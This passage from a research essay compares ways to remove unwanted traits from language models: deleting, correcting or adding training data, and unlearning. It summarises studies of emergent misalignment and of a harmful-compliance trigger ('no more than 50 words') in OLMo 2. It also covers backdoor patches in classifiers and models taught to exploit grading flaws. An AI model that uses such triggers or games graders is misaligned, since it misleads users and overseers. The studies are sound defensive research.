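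The developer's responsibility is clearer for the decision to release the model. The developer can measure a trait without knowing where it came from, and can then retrain, correct or withhold the model. If the developer had tested for the chatbot's habit of validating feelings and fixed it, the user with chest pain would not have received that answer from this chatbot, whichever documents had taught the habit. Testing can also detect traits that no one can find by reading the data, such as a preference transmitted through lists of numbers. If the developer replies that a competitor's chatbot would have given the same answer, and the competitor was also careless, the developer is making the same excuse as the two saboteurs.

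The developer's responsibility doesn't excuse a saboteur who deliberately corrupted the data, or a compiler who concealed a known problem. It also doesn't settle who should receive payment. Melcher argues that every proposed payment scheme needs records, made before training, of which works the developer took or licensed, because nobody can recover that information from the finished model. Melcher may be too pessimistic about large groups of works, since researchers can sometimes detect a group's influence by removing the whole group. But records of use would let a developer pay authors for using their work without showing that any one work changed the model.

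## Which sense matters for repair

Suppose the developer finds that her chatbot tells users with chest pain that their feelings are valid, and she wants the next version to tell them to see a doctor. She can delete the documents she suspects, replace the answers in them, add new documents, or edit the finished model. These repairs don't all rely on the same claim about where the behavior came from.

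If R is the set of suspected documents and Q a set of new ones, then:

- Deletion works if T(D without R) is low.
- Replacement works if T(D without R, plus Q) is low.
- Addition works if T(D plus Q) is low, with every old source still in the data.

Deleting R therefore works only if the trait depends on R. Replacing R only requires new content that counteracts the trait strongly enough, so it can work even if the trait didn't depend on R. Adding new documents works only if they outweigh all the old ones.

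In the earlier case, a model learns the habit whenever validating transcripts outnumber brisk ones. Suppose the data contain 1,000 validating transcripts and no brisk ones. A developer who only deletes transcripts must delete all 1,000 to prevent the habit. Replacing any 500 with brisk ones also prevents it, because neither kind then outnumbers the other, and so does adding 1,000 brisk ones without deleting any. Replacement takes half as many changes as addition because each replacement reduces the validating transcripts' lead by two, while each addition reduces it by one.

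### Correcting bad answers instead of deleting them

Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, compared deletion and replacement on the same documents. The initial dataset mixed 6,849 bad answers to medical questions, from a dataset known to cause emergent misalignment, one to one with ordinary chat. Epifano randomly chose 10%, 25% and 50% of the bad answers, with each larger set containing the smaller ones, and either deleted them or had a Gemini model correct them. Epifano instructed the model to answer the same question accurately and keep the original length and tone.

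Epifano fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct three times on each version of the data. Each fine-tuned model answered each of 56 general questions 20 times, and a judge model identified the misaligned answers. With the data unaltered, 28.5% of the coherent answers were misaligned.

| Share of bad answers changed | Misaligned after deletion | Misaligned after correction | Advantage of correction |
|---|---|---|---|
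| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% | 3.6 points (p = 0.10) |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% | 7.3 points (95% interval 1.5 to 13.2) |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% | 12.3 points (95% interval 10.0 to 14.5) |

Correcting a quarter of the bad answers lowered the misalignment rate by 9.0 points (6.8 to 11.2) compared with the untouched data. Deleting the same quarter lowered it by 1.7 points, with an interval from a fall of 5.4 to a rise of 2.0, so deletion may have had no effect. Deleting half lowered it by only 2.2 points, so the remaining half was enough to produce nearly all of the misalignment, as we would expect if the bad answers were redundant.

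The content of the corrections seems to matter more than whether the text is new. When Epifano had 10% of the bad answers paraphrased with their bad advice intact, the rate was 29.6%, a change of +1.2 points (−1.0 to +3.3). Correct answers that came with the dataset lowered the rate to 25.1%, about the same as Gemini's corrections did. Three runs are too few to rule out differences of a few points in either comparison.

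Adding correct answers to different questions gives part of the benefit of correcting the bad ones. After deleting a quarter of the bad answers, Epifano added the same number of correct answers to new medical questions, and the rate was 23.1%, about halfway between the rates for deletion and correction. In three further runs, this again worked better than deletion, but it was unclear whether it worked worse than correction.

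### Repeated bad answers

The experiment makes deletion look less effective than it is, because every model trained for 857 steps, which is one pass through the full mixture. Deletion shortened the mixture, so the model trained on some of the remaining bad answers twice. Deleting half of the bad answers therefore cut the number of times the model trained on a bad answer by only a third, from 6,849 to about 4,570.

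This can't explain the whole result. After Epifano corrected a quarter of the bad answers, the model still trained on a bad answer 5,137 times, more often than after half of them were deleted. Yet its misalignment rate was lower, at 19.5%, compared with 26.3% after the deletion.

Another version of the data replaced the deleted quarter of the bad answers, so that the model didn't have to repeat any answers in training. The replacements were human answers from Stack Exchange about home improvement, bicycles, the outdoors and pets. The rate was 26.3%, hardly different from the 26.8% after plain deletion, though the interval for the difference is wide (−5.6 to +4.5 points).

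When a language model answered the same Stack Exchange questions instead, the rate fell to 21.8%. The people who asked the questions had accepted the human answers, so those answers were presumably mostly correct too. Correctness alone probably doesn't explain why corrections work. Training on model-written answers may move the model back towards how it behaved before it was trained on the bad advice, but Epifano's experiments don't test this.

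Correction also beat deletion in other settings. With Gemma 4 12B, the advantage at 25% was 5.1 points (3.6 to 6.7), and deletion changed the rate by less than a point. With bad financial advice instead of medical advice, the advantage was 14.9 points (3.4 to 26.4). Another dataset taught Qwen to exploit flaws in how a task is graded. Deleting a quarter of its examples left the model's score for this behaviour at about 63 out of 100, while replacing them with honest answers lowered it to about 42. The original model scored 21.

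All of this comes from one paper by one independent researcher. The main experiments trained only a very small adapter on a single layer, and the intervals are wide because each version had only three runs. But Epifano chose the main comparisons before running them, and nearly all the main results held with two other judge models, so selective reporting or one odd judge is a less likely explanation.

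### Repairing a finished model

Epifano also continued training the already misaligned models for 107 steps on 1,712 examples. Corrections of the bad answers lowered the misalignment rate from 28.5% to 2.4%. Correct answers to other medical questions lowered it to 2.5%, and ordinary chat lowered it to 14.9%. Corrections reduced the rate by 12.5 points more than chat did (5.8 to 19.2).

The same 1,712 corrections had lowered the rate only to 19.5% when the model trained on them alongside the remaining bad answers. They seem to have far more effect when the model trains on them last, presumably because no bad answers then counteract them. This repair also didn't require knowing which bad answers had caused the misalignment, since correct answers to unrelated medical questions worked just as well.

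It is unknown whether the repair lasts. The repaired models' medical answers still scored more than ten points below the original model's on a 100-point scale. Epifano also didn't test prompts that resemble the bad training examples. Dubiński and colleagues found that misalignment can reappear on such prompts after it has vanished from the standard questions.

### When the wrong documents are corrected

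Replacing documents can do harm if the developer picks the wrong ones. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, found this kind of harm when they studied the preference tuning of OLMo 2, an earlier version of the Allen Institute's model. After the tuning, the model sometimes complied with a harmful request if the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". The preference data contained 378,341 pairs of answers, one accepted and one rejected. In many of the pairs that their method ranked highest, the accepted answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

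They removed the top-ranked pairs or switched their labels so that the model learned to prefer the refusal, then repeated the preference tuning. With the original data, 7.63% of the answers to the test prompts were harmful.

| Pairs changed | Top-ranked removed | Top-ranked switched | Random removed | Random switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 5.13% | 6.38% | 6.78% | 7.68% |
| 12,000 | 3.30% | 6.33% | 8.18% | 5.16% |
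| 30,000 | 2.86% | 1.66% | 6.67% | 4.96% |

Switching beat removal only for the largest set. When the pairs were ranked by gradients, switching also did better at 12,000 pairs, and when a language-model judge ranked them, it never did better. This is puzzling because switching a bad pair both removes it and adds its opposite, which should help more than removal alone at every size. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that a small number of corrected pairs can't overcome the noise in the rest. Chance may also explain some of the pattern, since their error bars cover variation between test prompts but not between training runs.

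Switching 30,000 pairs also lowered the model's score on a mathematics test from 72.5% to 68.2% and raised needless refusals from 6.8% to 11.2%. Switching random pairs did nearly the same damage. Many of the top-ranked 30,000 probably had correct labels, and switching those teaches the model to prefer the worse answer. Removing the same pairs left the mathematics score unchanged and raised needless refusals less. Removal is therefore safer when the developer isn't sure which documents are bad, provided the trait depends on them.

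In this case it largely did. Removing the top-ranked pairs cut the harmful answers by 63%. The answers in the data came from 20 language models. Removing all the pairs from the four models most over-represented near the top of one ranking cut the harmful answers by 85%. By contrast, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that removing 60,000 pairs chosen by Xiao and Aranguri's method did not reduce a model's tendency to agree with users, and concludes that the tendency is spread thinly through the data. But redundant sources or a poor ranking would give the same result.

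### Rewriting influential examples

Influence scores may be more useful for choosing which training examples to rewrite than which to delete. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied abstention, a model's tendency to decline questions that have no reliable answer. From the fine-tuning data of four small open models, they selected the 2.5% of examples with the highest influence on abstention and the 2.5% with the lowest. They then deleted each set, doubled its weight, or kept its prompts and rewrote the responses.

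Deletion and doubling had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to what the scores predicted. Rewriting the responses as abstentions made the models abstain more, and rewriting them as direct answers made the models abstain less. Both effects were larger than those of rewriting random examples, so the ranking had found prompts where changing the response had an unusually large effect.

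This doesn't show that the original responses caused the models' abstention. An influence score applies to the original response, and rewriting an example changes what the model learns from it. Luo and colleagues also found that rewriting reversed the influence of many low-scoring examples, from discouraging abstention to encouraging it. A successful rewrite is therefore evidence about the new response at that prompt, and a developer can't use it to credit or blame the old one. The same holds for the Gemini experiment, where replacing a few hundred answers removed a trait that remained when those answers were deleted.

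Rewriting worked similarly for refusals of harmful requests in OLMo 2 7B, but one version halved the model's score on a test of needless refusals. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had begun to refuse too much. But the score fell just as far when they rewrote the same examples to discourage refusal, so needless refusal may not fully explain the drop.

### Adding documents in pretraining

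Pretraining is the best test of adding data, because developers can rarely find every old source in hundreds of billions of tokens. *Alignment Pretraining* trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied only the text about AI. For some models, a filter removed most text about AI and negative portrayals of intelligent machines, about 9% of the pretraining data. Other models kept this text and also trained on synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved well or badly in high-stakes situations.

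The researchers then asked each model to choose between two actions in thousands of scenarios, divided into two sets. The synthetic documents covered only one set. The table gives the share of misaligned choices.

| Pretraining data | Covered scenarios | Other scenarios | Covered scenarios, after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Unfiltered, good examples added | 9% | 6% | 9% |
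| Filtered, good examples added | 4% | 4% | 7% |
| Unfiltered, bad examples added | 51% | 40% | 21% |

Adding good examples worked much better than filtering, even though all the old text remained. Filtering lowered the rate in the covered scenarios by 14 points without the good examples, but by only 5 points with them. Removing the old documents matters less once the new ones outweigh them.

Timing mattered here too. Another model was trained on the good examples only in an extra stage of one billion tokens at the end, where they made up half the data. Before SFT, that model chose the misaligned action in only 1% of the covered scenarios. After SFT and DPO, and without special instructions, the rate was 15%. The rate was 13% for the model trained on about ten times as many good examples throughout, and 35% for the unfiltered model.

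The effect may be fairly narrow. Stories about kind and loyal AI companions helped much less than documents written for the test scenarios. Good examples in pretraining also did not protect the models from emergent misalignment when the researchers later fine-tuned them on harmful data. Each test question had only two options, and the researchers couldn't afford to repeat the pretraining with other seeds.

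### Unlearning

Unlearning edits a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain documents. Success is usually judged by comparison with a model retrained without them. That standard makes sense for someone who wants her private data out of a model, but it gives unlearning the same weakness as deletion. If T(D without R) is high, a model that has perfectly unlearned R still has the trait.

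Goel, Prabhu and colleagues demonstrated this with image classifiers in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024). In one experiment, they added a small white patch to some training images and gave them all the same label, so the classifier learned to assign that label to any image with the patch. In another, they swapped labels between two classes, such as cats and dogs. They assumed that the developer had found only some of the altered images.

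Retraining without the altered images the developer had found often failed to correct the classifier. Even when she had found 80% of them and altered images made up only 1% of the training data, the remaining 20% could sustain the bad behaviour. Methods that imitate retraining failed too. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) repeats the point that a retrained model is not the right standard when altered data may remain.

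One method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, did better than retraining in the patch experiment. It weakens the parameters that matter most for the identified images, and it removed the effect of the patch when the developer had found only 10% of the altered images. It could do this because it doesn't closely imitate deletion. But it lowered accuracy on ordinary images and failed completely with the swapped labels.

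If the developer unlearns the counselling transcripts and the chatbot still tells people that their feelings are valid, she can't tell whether the edit failed or worked perfectly. She first needs to decide whether she wants a model that never saw the transcripts or one without the habit. If she wants to remove the habit, she should judge the edit by the trait score, not by how closely the model resembles one retrained without the transcripts.

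### What contributed and what will help next

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, distinguish the data that shaped a model from the data that would improve it now. A document that taught a skill may be useless once the model has learned it, and a document that did nothing early in training may become useful later. They define the value of a change a to the data as

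Δ(a | θₜ, w, Bₜ),

the change it would make to a chosen score, given the model's current weights θₜ, the present mix of data w and the remaining training budget Bₜ. An influence score for a past document doesn't supply this number.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, the effect of the bad examples depended on when they were added, so nobody could have predicted it from the content of the documents alone. Adding them throughout pretraining made the finished model less misaligned than the unfiltered one after SFT and DPO, at 21% compared with 34%. Adding them only near the end made it more misaligned, at about 42%. Early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for later training to target.

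In a paper with no new experiments, Matlin and colleagues describe one by Coalson and colleagues (2025) on toxic language in a small Pythia model. Removing the 10% of documents with the most influence on toxicity reduced it by at most 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced it by a third but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. Targeting tokens instead of whole documents worked better. When Coalson and colleagues penalised small clusters of influential tokens during pretraining, about 2% of all tokens, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level.

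A developer who plans to correct documents needs to know how much rewriting each one would help. Epifano found that attribution was a poor guide to this. The method that had best predicted the effects of deletion on ten groups of examples, with a correlation of 0.87, had a correlation of −0.05 on twenty new groups. Correcting the 685 examples it ranked highest gave a misalignment rate of 25.1%, compared with 22.3% for the 685 that a judge model rated most harmful, and the judge took far less computation.

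The table lists repairs for four patterns of causes. Most of these pairings are inferences, because few experiments have identified the pattern and then compared the repairs.

| Pattern of causes | Repair it favours | Test that identifies it | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| One necessary source | Delete it, or correct it if the errors are clear | Removing it lowers the trait far more than removing the same amount at random | Direct for deletion, from *Deep Ignorance* and Xiao and Aranguri, though both removed large groups |
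| Redundant sources | Correct many of the answers, or train on corrections last | The trait survives the removal of each source, and each source produces it alone | Epifano's results support the repair; that the bad answers were redundant is an inference |
| Trait learned at an earlier stage | Add good examples to that stage or after it | The starting model shows the trait when prompted to act as an assistant, and unrelated fine-tuning data bring it out | Inference; *Alignment Pretraining* shows only that such additions can last through SFT and DPO |
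| Many small contributions | Add or correct data on a large scale | Small parts of the data produce little of the trait, and it weakens steadily as more data are removed | Inference |
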